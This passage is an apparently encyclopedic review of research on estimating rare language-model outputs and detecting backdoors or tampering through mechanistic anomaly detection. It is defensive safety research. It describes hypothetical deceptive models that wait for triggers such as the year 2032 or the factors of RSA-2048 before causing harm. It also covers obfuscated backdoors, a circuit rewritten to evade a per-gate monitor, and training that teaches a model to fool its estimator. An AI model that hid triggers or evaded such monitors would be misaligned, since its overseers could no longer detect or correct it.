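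In its 2025 post, ARC said it hoped to publish its results in the coming months. It has since published its methods for random products, and Wu and colleagues have published theirs for random networks. But ARC's list of posts, which continues past the announcement of its contest in May 2026, doesn't include the result on trained second layers. ARC has kept working on the problem behind that result. In 2026 Hilton wrote that the team had been studying sums of linked tables in their own right, partly because harder networks seem to require them.

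## Can it estimate rare outputs of language models?

Heuristic arguments can partly estimate rare outputs, but so far only with the help of sampling. In 2024 two ARC researchers tried to estimate how often small language models produce very rare outputs. Their method based on the presumption of independence did better than plain sampling but worse than methods that search for inputs leading to the rare output. In 2026 two other researchers scored the same methods differently, and their ranking reversed. None of these methods computes its estimate from the weights alone.

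### From a detector to a training signal

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from September 2024, works through the plan behind low probability estimation, which is to train a model against a catastrophe detector. In its example, an AI engineering assistant M must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. The detector C returns 1 if a suggestion would be catastrophic, and D is a distribution of project descriptions. The number to estimate is

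$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big].$$

Developers would adjust M to lower this number while a red team, whose job is to make the model fail, changed D to raise it. The developers couldn't run the detector on everything M suggests after training, because ARC assumes that this would take too many resources. Blocking an action in an emergency could also be dangerous.

The detector would be a weaker AI system that the developers trust. It would get more time than M, question M about each part of M's suggestion, run its own experiments, and flag whatever it didn't understand. It doesn't have to catch every catastrophe, because even a small chance of catching each one would give a model that deliberately causes harm a higher estimated rate than a harmless model. This fails if M knows of harmful actions that the detector has no chance of recognizing, or if harmless models set off false alarms more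 often than the detector catches a deceptive model. ARC put little work into better detectors because it thought the estimation was more likely to fail.

Estimating the probability of a rare output depends on finding structure. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector that fires only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions all hold. A few million runs are enough to roughly estimate the probability of each condition, and multiplying the three results gives a rough estimate of the detector's 10⁻¹⁸ chance of firing.

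At a billion requests a day, an accident with a chance of 10⁻¹⁸ would happen about once in three million years. That is rare enough to ignore only if the inputs stay the same, because the chance can rise enormously when they change. In Hilton's example, a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Developers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model would detect details that don't fit. They could instead fill in the details at random, including the president's name. Suppose three units inside the model each check one detail, and the model turns harmful when all three are active. If each is active on one random newspaper in a million, the chance is 10⁻¹⁸ and no test will find the problem, but in 2032 real newspapers will have all three details right and the chance will be close to 1.

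An estimator that accounted for how the three units combine could reveal the danger years earlier, without anyone having to write a convincing newspaper. In its 2026 account of the plan, the Alignment Research Center stresses that developers wouldn't need even one example of catastrophic behavior.

### Rare tokens as stand-ins for catastrophes

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reported the first test on language models. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Each model reads a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each of 48,262 possible next tokens a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit, so only the input was random. They picked a harmless target token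 to stand in for a catastrophic output and estimated how often a random input would produce it.

The inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long and came from eight distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code ending in a colon, jumbled English words, and capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed". In every distribution, each token was independent of the others.

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities. They chose targets, usually 256 of them, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that many random inputs, even the most common targets would each appear less than once on average.

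If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the score is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1,$$

known as the Itakura–Saito loss. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, however rare the target is. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss, and several of the methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced every estimate x with axᶜ + b before scoring it. They chose a, b and c to minimize the loss for each method and distribution, leaving out the target they were about to score. This step requires the true probabilities of the other targets, which developers wouldn't have in practice.

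### Two ways to search for inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution Q, under which the target is more common, and corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here D(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of input x under the two distributions, and the last factor is 1 when the model outputs the target t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model outputs t only when the input begins with a certain token, which happens once in a million inputs under D. If Q puts that token first half of the time, each success counts for 10⁻⁶/0.5, or two millionths. A thousand inputs sampled from Q then give the probability to within about 3%. Sampling from D would take a billion inputs to reach the same accuracy.

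Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds Q one position at a time. It runs a batch of 256 inputs and calculates the gradient of the target's logit, which predicts how much each possible token at each position would raise or lower it. It averages these predictions into a score sᵢ for position i and makes the helpful tokens more common:

$$Q_i(x_i)\;\propto\;D_i(x_i)\,e^{s_i(x_i)/T}.$$

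The constant T controls how strongly Q favors high-scoring tokens. The next batch comes from the updated Q, and the scores improve over 256 batches. ITGIS then averages the corrected estimates from all the batches to get its final answer. Because it treats positions separately, it can miss a target that appears only when, for example, the last two tokens are the same.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it scores whole inputs. Its sampling distribution Q is proportional to D(x) · exp(target's logit / T). MHIS can't sample from Q directly, so it takes a random walk through inputs. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs with approximately their probabilities under Q. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient,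 a method for finding prompts that get around a model's safety training. MHIS discards the first third of the walk, which still depends on the starting point, and calculates the estimate from the rest.

### Two ways to extrapolate from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random inputs, without searching for one that produces the target. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It treats this gap as normally distributed and uses that distribution to estimate the chance that the target's logit is the highest, with a few constants adjusted to fit the true probabilities.

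Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) is closer to ARC's ideas. It works with the 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the activations.
2. Change coordinates so that the activations are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the model output the target, and call its direction d.
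4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, and return the fraction of the n² combinations that produce the target.

In the last step, QLD presumes that a and b are independent, though the change of coordinates guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. It can then pair every a with every b, which turns 65,536 real activation vectors into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, enough to contain one-in-a-billion events. The program doesn't have to build them all, because for each b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. It can sort the a's once and count how many fall in each interval.

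QLD improves most on ordinary sampling when a and b contribute equally to the rare output. In Wu and Hilton's idealized case of two normal variables, QLD would need about 30,000 samples to detect a one-in-a-billion event if the contributions were equal. If b contributes twice as much as a, QLD needs about 100,000. If everything depends on a, it needs a billion, as ordinary sampling does.

### The search methods win

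Averaged over the eight distributions, the losses were as follows, and lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling, which can't distinguish between the targets at this budget. An estimate scores 1.5 if it is about 11 times too high or just under four times too low, so none of these methods is precise, even after the adjustment that uses the true probabilities.

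QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model with Spanish text. Its advantage over the constant guess also shrank with depth, from a 32% lower loss at one layer to 18% at four, while that of MHIS grew from 38% to 44%. Giving QLD many more samples reduced its loss, but the loss leveled off above those of the search methods. The remaining error therefore comes from the assumption that a and b are independent.

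Matolcsi, who liked the paper, calls it a negative result for ARC's methods. This is a fair verdict on the experiment, especially since ARC says more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the search methods it used. ARC didn't try them because it cared more about the alternatives to sampling.

This is weaker evidence about ARC's agenda, because QLD uses so little of the approach ARC has in mind. QLD analyzes only the last layer and learns the distribution of activations by running the model. It isn't mechanistic by ARC's own standard, since it assumes activations on new inputs will resemble the recorded ones. Hilton said he hoped for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers.

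Wu and Hilton give two reasons to keep working on estimates that don't depend on finding inputs. First, a search can fail completely where an estimate is easy, as with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an estimate that doesn't require finding such inputs could reduce failures that no search finds.

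The hash example shows that such cases exist, but it is an easy one for the presumption of independence because a good hash, unlike a trained model, has no structure to overlook.

### Going deeper than the last layer

ARC had already explained why it considers the natural next step fundamentally flawed. That step is to follow a distribution of activations through every layer, as covariance propagation does.

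Suppose h is a complicated function that returns 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. The first layer of a network calculates h(x) and passes it on along with x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. But a model of the first layer's activations can't capture how h(x) depends on x, so it represents h(x) as a coin flip. At the second layer, it represents h(x) as another, independent coin flip, which gives an estimated 50% chance of agreement. ARC concluded that an estimator has to analyze all the layers together.

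A second problem is deciding which combinations of activations the estimator should allow. If it allows combinations that no input could produce, a network that checks its own consistency will appear to fail those checks. But if it doesn't, it can't account for possibilities it is unable to rule out. Suppose a function is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on exactly one of N inputs, and no fast algorithm can tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2N), but an estimator restricted to real inputs has to return 0 unless it can find the input where the function is 1. ARC suggested calculating estimates from summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, without requiring that any actual distribution have all of them. Wu and colleagues later did something similar for random networks, where cumulants gave useful estimates of some rare events.

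### A different score reverses the order

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models, distributions and true probabilities. They objected to adjusting the estimates with true probabilities before scoring, because those probabilities are exactly what a developer lacks. Their own loss leaves the estimates as they are:

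$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, a guess ten times too low gives about the same loss as a guess ten times too high.

Parulekar and Liu also fixed an error in the published QLD code that made the search for the direction d reject some valid vectors. They report that the fix improves QLD's results. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in this part of the code but didn't expect them to matter.

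Their own method, GA-AMLS, also works with activations. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors and keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target. It copies these until there are 2,000 again, moves each copy around at random without letting it fall below the new threshold, and repeats. If 40% survive each round, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4²³ is roughly 10⁻⁹. The estimate is the product of the surviving fractions. With α = 1.5, the average losses were:

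| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Both activation methods now beat both search methods at every depth, and QLD no longer gets worse as layers are added. The main reason is probably that the search methods often found no input that produced a rare target and so returned zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had replaced those zeros with a reasonable small number. At these settings, the penalty for estimating zero for a one-in-ten-million target is about 330, while the penalty for an error of a factor of ten is about 3.

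The new score is closer to how developers would use an estimate, since the most dangerous error in a safety test is an estimate of zero for an output that can occur. But QLD does well partly because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. When Parulekar and Liu raised α to 2, which penalizes underestimates more, QLD beat GA-AMLS as well. Overestimating is useful if a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, but it doesn't show that a method has captured more of the model's structure.

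The accuracy of GA-AMLS depended heavily on the assumed distribution of activations. Parulekar and Liu tried the method on twelve targets with hexadecimal inputs and the two-layer model. Eleven of the twelve estimates were at least a thousand times too low when they assumed a normal distribution, but only one was when they assumed a distribution that makes extreme values more common. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the search methods, and it may reach activations that no actual text would produce.

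The true probabilities are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion target appeared only about four times in Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability could easily be off by half. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at α = 1.5.

### Rivals that handle complete responses

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic catastrophe, since a simple filter could block it. The failures people worry about involve long responses or actions in the world. Wu and Hilton note that the formal problem can cover these. For example, to define "the model writes buggy code", one could ask GPT-4 whether the code has bugs and count how often it answers yes. But they didn't test any such cases. Several other groups have worked on rare failures in complete responses, mostly by using samples more efficiently.

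One approach extrapolates from the worst cases seen so far. As Parulekar and Liu describe it, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measures the probability, over repeated answers, that each query in a limited set produces a harmful behavior. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the risk over many more queries. Suppose the worst of 1,000 queries produces the behavior once in a million tries, and the worst of 10,000 produces it once in 100,000. If the trend continued, the worst of ten million would produce it about once in a hundred.

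In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate how often a model's randomly sampled answers to a fixed query are harmful. They alter the model's activations to create an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and use importance sampling to estimate how likely the original model is to give them. According to Parulekar and Liu, this takes far fewer samples than plain sampling. Dorman and colleagues (2026) apply a random walk like the one in MHIS to whole responses instead of inputs.

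Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, by Aranguri and Pernice, in May 2026. A rollout is one complete run of the model. A thirtyfold reduction would be valuable for failures that happen once in ten thousand or a million runs. For a one-in-a-billion failure, it would cut the runs needed for 10% accuracy from 100 billion to about 3 billion.

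These methods are more practical today than anything ARC has for language models, but they wouldn't necessarily help with the model that waits for 2032. A forecast from the worst queries assumes that future queries will be similar to those already tested, and the tests would contain no sign of the trigger. Likewise, the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed query could be tiny if that query doesn't contain the trigger. ARC's approach is meant for this case, but nobody has shown that it works.

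### Would the estimates be useful?

Matolcsi doubts that ARC's estimates would be much use even if the methods improved. His objections depend on how developers would use the number.

The actual failure rate among real users can depend on correlations in how those users behave, which may not appear anywhere in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. But unkind people may also tend to be untruthful. If the same two prompts had all three properties, the rate would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

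ARC's answer, as Matolcsi reports it, is that an estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the weights contain information about the correlation, the explanation should include it, and otherwise nobody can expect better. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he thinks it gives up on predicting ordinary misbehavior, because a model usually has no idea how often users will provoke it. (ARC's proposals for learning about unknown input distributions are a separate matter.)

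Alternatively, developers could ignore the exact value and just train the model to lower it. Matolcsi finds this more promising, and thinks research with much simpler tools than ARC's could be fairly useful. He sees several obstacles to the ambitious version. The red team would have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs on which the model might misbehave, without knowing a specific input that causes misbehavior. The estimate would also have to be very reliable, because training might otherwise teach the model to fool the estimator.

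Hilton's random newspapers address the first of these difficulties, because the red team only needs to know which details to vary, not which details are right. This works if the model checks a few facts that people can guess, but less well if it checks many facts or obscure ones.

### Estimates lost in the noise

A model could also choose a signal that almost never occurs in any distribution developers would write down. Matolcsi takes an example from Christiano, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Some day people will have enough computing power to factor it, and the model can then check the factors by multiplying them.

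A randomly chosen prime of the right length has about a 10⁻³⁰⁵ chance of being one of the factors, so even a perfect estimator would give an astronomically small risk. If the same model had a 10⁻¹² chance of causing a catastrophe by accident, removing the hidden plan would change the total risk only around the 305th decimal place. Any error in estimating the accident risk would hide that change, so the estimate would give training no signal to remove the plan.

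Hilton suggests that developers might define a distribution indirectly, for instance as the inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros, even though they can't produce one. An estimator that reasons from a description might handle this, but a method that needs samples could not. The same idea would cover RSA-2048 if someone asked about inputs that contain its factors, though they would first have to suspect that the factors were the signal.

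ARC concedes that the basic method can't solve the case where a model expects to see a particular input that the red team can't produce, because the red team won't learn how the model would behave on it. ARC hopes to understand future inputs as well as the model does, so that the estimate also accounts for anything the model expects. Matolcsi knew of no actual proposal for doing so.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

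Matolcsi's biggest worry is that good estimates may be impossible. As a test, he proposes estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in a huge number of unlikely ways, and he doesn't see how anyone could add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web as it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds.

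Complexity theory supports part of this worry. ARC accepts that estimating the average output of an arbitrary program accurately is at least NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Its reply is that an estimate can be reasonable without being accurate in every case, and it illustrates this with logical formulas such as

$$(x_1\vee\neg x_3\vee x_4)\wedge(\neg x_2\vee x_3\vee\neg x_5)\wedge(x_2\vee\neg x_4\vee x_5).$$

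Each bracket is true for 7/8 of the ways to assign true or false to the variables. If the brackets were independent, all three would be true for (7/8)³, or about 67%, of assignments. The actual figure is 20 out of 32, or 62.5%, because no two of these brackets can be false at once. Nobody knows a fast way to compute the exact figure for large formulas, but (7/8)ᶜ is the correct average over random formulas with c such brackets.

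A trained network is not random, so the same default would work very badly for it. ARC instead plans to record structure as training creates it. If training produced a model that deliberately causes harm, the record should contain evidence of this. The argument makes it plausible that this evidence exists, but doesn't provide an algorithm for extracting it.

ARC sometimes states its goal as knowing the probability as well as the model does, or as well as the training process does. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand what this means for a case like the ChatGPT question, and says he still can't explain it. He can make sense of it only for a model that is planning to act on some signal and has its own estimate of the signal's probability. Extracting that estimate would be very useful, but he regards this as the old problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. He doubts that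 following a distribution of inputs through the network would help, because the information is in the particular run where the model makes its plan.

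## Can it detect good-looking behavior that arises for the wrong reason?

Mechanistic anomaly detection, ARC's other intended use for explanations, is meant to detect whether a model produced an individual output in the usual way. It doesn't require an estimate of how often the model fails.

ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond, and an AI model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the cameras will show a diamond whether it is safe or a thief has taken it and fed them a false picture. The model may well represent the difference internally, since predicting the pictures requires modeling what happens in the vault. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such information out of a model when people can't check the answer.

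### The normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, approaches the problem without asking the model anything. It starts from a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. In these cases, the model's predictions follow a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from different cameras are consistent, and the object looks the same from one frame to the next.

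ARC wants to explain the model's prediction starting from its weights, rather than by saying that training made the model match reality. If the model simulates physics, for example, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the atoms were not stable, so the explanation no longer accounts for the picture. This is true even if the fake is an atom-for-atom copy. Atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to put matching atoms in the same places.

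Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. The mechanistic kind looks for unusual handling of an input, so a strange input can pass and an ordinary-looking one can fail. ARC's proposed procedure has four steps:

1. Find an explanation π for why the diamond usually appears safe in the trusted data.
2. Choose a small number ε, larger than the share of this behavior that tampering could account for in that data.
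3. Consider every sub-explanation that keeps some of the mechanisms in π, drops the others, and still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior.
4. For a new input, find the sub-explanation of this kind that accounts for the least. If it leaves the behavior unexplained, flag the input.

The number ε is needed because even a carefully built data set may leave some chance of tampering, and π would then include tampering among its mechanisms. Nobody knows which parts of π describe tampering, so the procedure assumes the worst case.

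Suppose the diamond appears safe for three reasons. In 99% of cases nobody tries to steal it, in 0.99% a lock stops the thief, and in 0.01% someone tampers with the cameras. Let ε be 0.1%. A sub-explanation can drop tampering and still account for 99.99% of cases, so the procedure flags an input that depends on tampering. The sub-explanation can't drop the lock, because it would then account for only 99.01%. In this simple setting, the procedure flags exactly those reasons whose share is at most ε.

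It can therefore flag harmless inputs too. If a billion different reasons are equally common and ε is one in a billion, each is rare enough to drop. ARC considers these false alarms manageable, since a smaller ε would prevent them. The procedure also depends on forming sub-explanations by including or omitting mechanisms. If they could omit individual inputs, one could always drop the new input and still explain nearly all the others, so the procedure would flag every input.

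Xu gave a simpler example in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. A model checks the date every day, behaves well before day 50, and plans to kill everyone from then on. Training covers only the first 40 days. Any explanation of the model's good behavior in training has to include that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the detector can flag the change without predicting what the model will do. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it, although ARC notes that in some situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

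The same rule would flag a harmless model the first time the date 2024 appeared in its input. Xu's answer covers only inputs from the same distribution as the trusted data. If something never happened in a million trusted samples, it should happen in only about one in a million new ones, and more samples would lower that rate. This works for any single kind of novelty, but less well if there are very many rare kinds, because most inputs may then be new in some way.

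### A game about backdoors

A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a secret trigger. Backdoors are a convenient test for anomaly detection because a backdoored model has two mechanisms by construction, and the researcher knows which one is active. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, turned the test into a game about functions that return 0 or 1:

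1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a random input or f\* and the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

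The defender can read the function's complete description, and would win half of the games by guessing.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger x\*, because otherwise it could plant a backdoor by removing one that was already there. Suppose the class contains the functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who saw x\* first could let f be the function that returns 1 on x\*, and let f\* be one that returns 1 on some other random input. The defender would then see the same thing in both cases.

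With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If this number is d, the best chance is

$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The winning method is to relearn the function. The defender runs the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones, and uses the results to predict the answer on the input in question. After many repetitions with fresh inputs, the defender takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function. With d = 100 and ε = one in a million, each round uses about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins about 99.85% of games. But the VC dimension generally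 grows with a network's size, so for large networks the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers.

This method takes exponential time in general, but a fast version exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. Christiano and colleagues also found that for decision trees, defense is faster than any learning algorithm. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are random bits, only one in 2ᵏ reaches a given leaf k checks deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one input in a million reaches a leaf 30 or more checks deep. The original and backdoored trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as the trigger in both trees. They are only allowed to disagree on very few inputs, so at least one of those two leaves must be deep. Because the trigger is chosen at random, it rarely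 reaches a deep leaf in the original tree, so the deep leaf is usually in the backdoored tree. The defender therefore only has to check how deep the input goes in the tree it is given.

The authors call this defense mechanistic because it relies on how the tree arrives at its answer and never runs the tree on any other input. It is the closest thing in the paper to what ARC wants for neural networks.

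Their negative result concerns polynomial-size circuits, which can represent essentially any program that runs quickly. No fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing, provided that two standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is possible, which means efficiently scrambling programs without changing what they do. If two equally long programs behave identically, no fast algorithm can tell which one a scrambled version came from. In 2021, cryptographers showed how to build iO from well-studied assumptions.

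The attacker's original function is a scrambled program that uses a secret key to produce bits that look like coin flips. To plant the backdoor, the attacker replaces the key with a version that works everywhere except at x\*, writes the opposite answer for x\* into the program, and scrambles the result. The scrambling hides that x\* gets special treatment. Without the original key, the correct answer at x\* looks like a coin flip, so the wrong answer looks just as plausible.

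Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but it could plausibly produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense. A defender with the original key could easily find the trigger, which fits ARC's plan to watch networks during training.

A smaller example may be a more immediate warning, because it needs no cryptography. It shows that a backdoor can evade a monitor that checks each gate of a circuit for unusual combinations of signals. Take a formula on 20 bits that returns 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and add a backdoor that also returns 1 when the first 19 bits are 1 and the last is 0. If the backdoor is written the obvious way, part of it is active on only one input in 524,288, and a monitor would notice it. Thomas Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of signals at least one time in eight, so the trigger causes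 nothing unusual at any single gate. Rewriting the formula before monitoring it might expose the backdoor, but nobody has a general method for this.

The game also only imperfectly represents the danger ARC has in mind, which is a model that behaves well only in situations it classifies as training. The situation in which such a model acts against its developers is not chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues therefore put little trust in defenses based on relearning, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. They expect mechanistic defenses to transfer better, but have few examples of them.

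### Catching tampering in practice

Other groups have built detectors for language models, but none uses a heuristic explanation. Most rely on statistics of a model's activations or on probes, which are small classifiers trained on those activations.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, turns the vault into a test. In its short Python programs, a protector and a robber each act on a vault that holds a diamond, and the programs measure the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, and other lines make the vault always report a diamond's shine and description, so all three measurements indicate a diamond that isn't there.

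The training data for each version of the test included 5,000 trusted programs without successful tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10% of the untrusted programs, all the measurements were falsely positive, but the detectors had no labels showing which ones. The score was the AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1.

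Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault task. One of them trained a probe to recognize programs whose measurements disagreed, on the theory that failed tampering looks like successful tampering in the model's internal activations. It also did best on a set of stories, written by GPT-4, in which an AI either earns a profit or fools its auditors, though it was far from perfect. On a fourth data set, where the task was to tell whether code that passed its tests was really correct, none of the techniques came close to a model trained on the true answers. This is the most realistic of the four tasks, but even the models trained on the true answers could barely do it.

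### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to give wrong answers in a known context. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob, such as accepting a sum only when its first digit is one too high. The group, from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the University of Washington, applied this to eight language models and twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

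Their detector saw only Alice's easy questions. It recorded the outputs x of probes at every layer, calculated their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scored each new question by its distance from the mean, adjusted for how much the outputs normally vary:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC that caught 90% of Bob's answers would still flag about 15% of Alice's. Mallen and colleagues note that choosing a threshold could be difficult when the trusted examples are all easy and the new ones are hard.

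The test was also flawed because every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing the name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced Alice and Bob with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used only names that weren't in that data. Detection was worse or no better with the new names in nearly every comparison.

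They tried many detectors on two models with seven and eight billion weights. The average AUROC depended heavily on the questions:

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of names differently in all four cases, so there was something to detect despite the low scores. Changing the statistic hardly helped, because detectors based on activations mostly made the same distinctions. Another type of detector estimated how changes inside the model would affect its answer, which is a little closer to examining mechanisms. It sometimes found a signal where the activation detectors found none, but it was worse overall. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked on every model and task, but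 that detectors like these might be useful when little is at stake.

### Comparing mechanisms by disturbing the weights

The best results so far come from a method that doesn't use activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a trained model's weights and record how much each change affects the model's support for its original answer. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, the same changes should affect both. The detector flags a new input if its record correlates weakly with those of trusted inputs.

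They tested this on language models that gave a hateful reply when the prompt contained a trigger. In the hardest cases, the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, or training had deliberately made the activations look normal. AUROC scores for Gemma 2, a model with about two billion weights, were:

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Weight disturbance |
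|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, later in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Activations made to look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

With a fixed phrase, the method scored about 0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B too. It needs much more computation than activation statistics, and a trusted set in which both the model's reasoning and its answers are sound. On image models, the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next-best method, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. When only one training example in a thousand contained the backdoor, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

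Even an AUROC of 0.999 would leave many false alarms in a large service. Under the same normal assumption as before, a detector that caught 90% of anomalies would also flag about one in a thousand harmless requests. For a service that handled a billion requests a day, that would be about a million false alarms daily.

Keenan and colleagues describe their method as testing whether trusted examples can explain an output, but they use "explain" in a different sense from ARC. Their method runs altered copies of the model to measure how similar inputs are, and deduces nothing from the structure of the weights. They argue that it works because a backdoor must leave normal answers alone, so it has to depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect those answers. A scheming model might not fit this description. In ARC's example, a model uses the same knowledge and planning to give honest answers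 in training and dishonest ones later, so disturbing the weights could affect both in similar ways. Keenan and colleagues didn't test such a model.

### When the unusual reason is harmless

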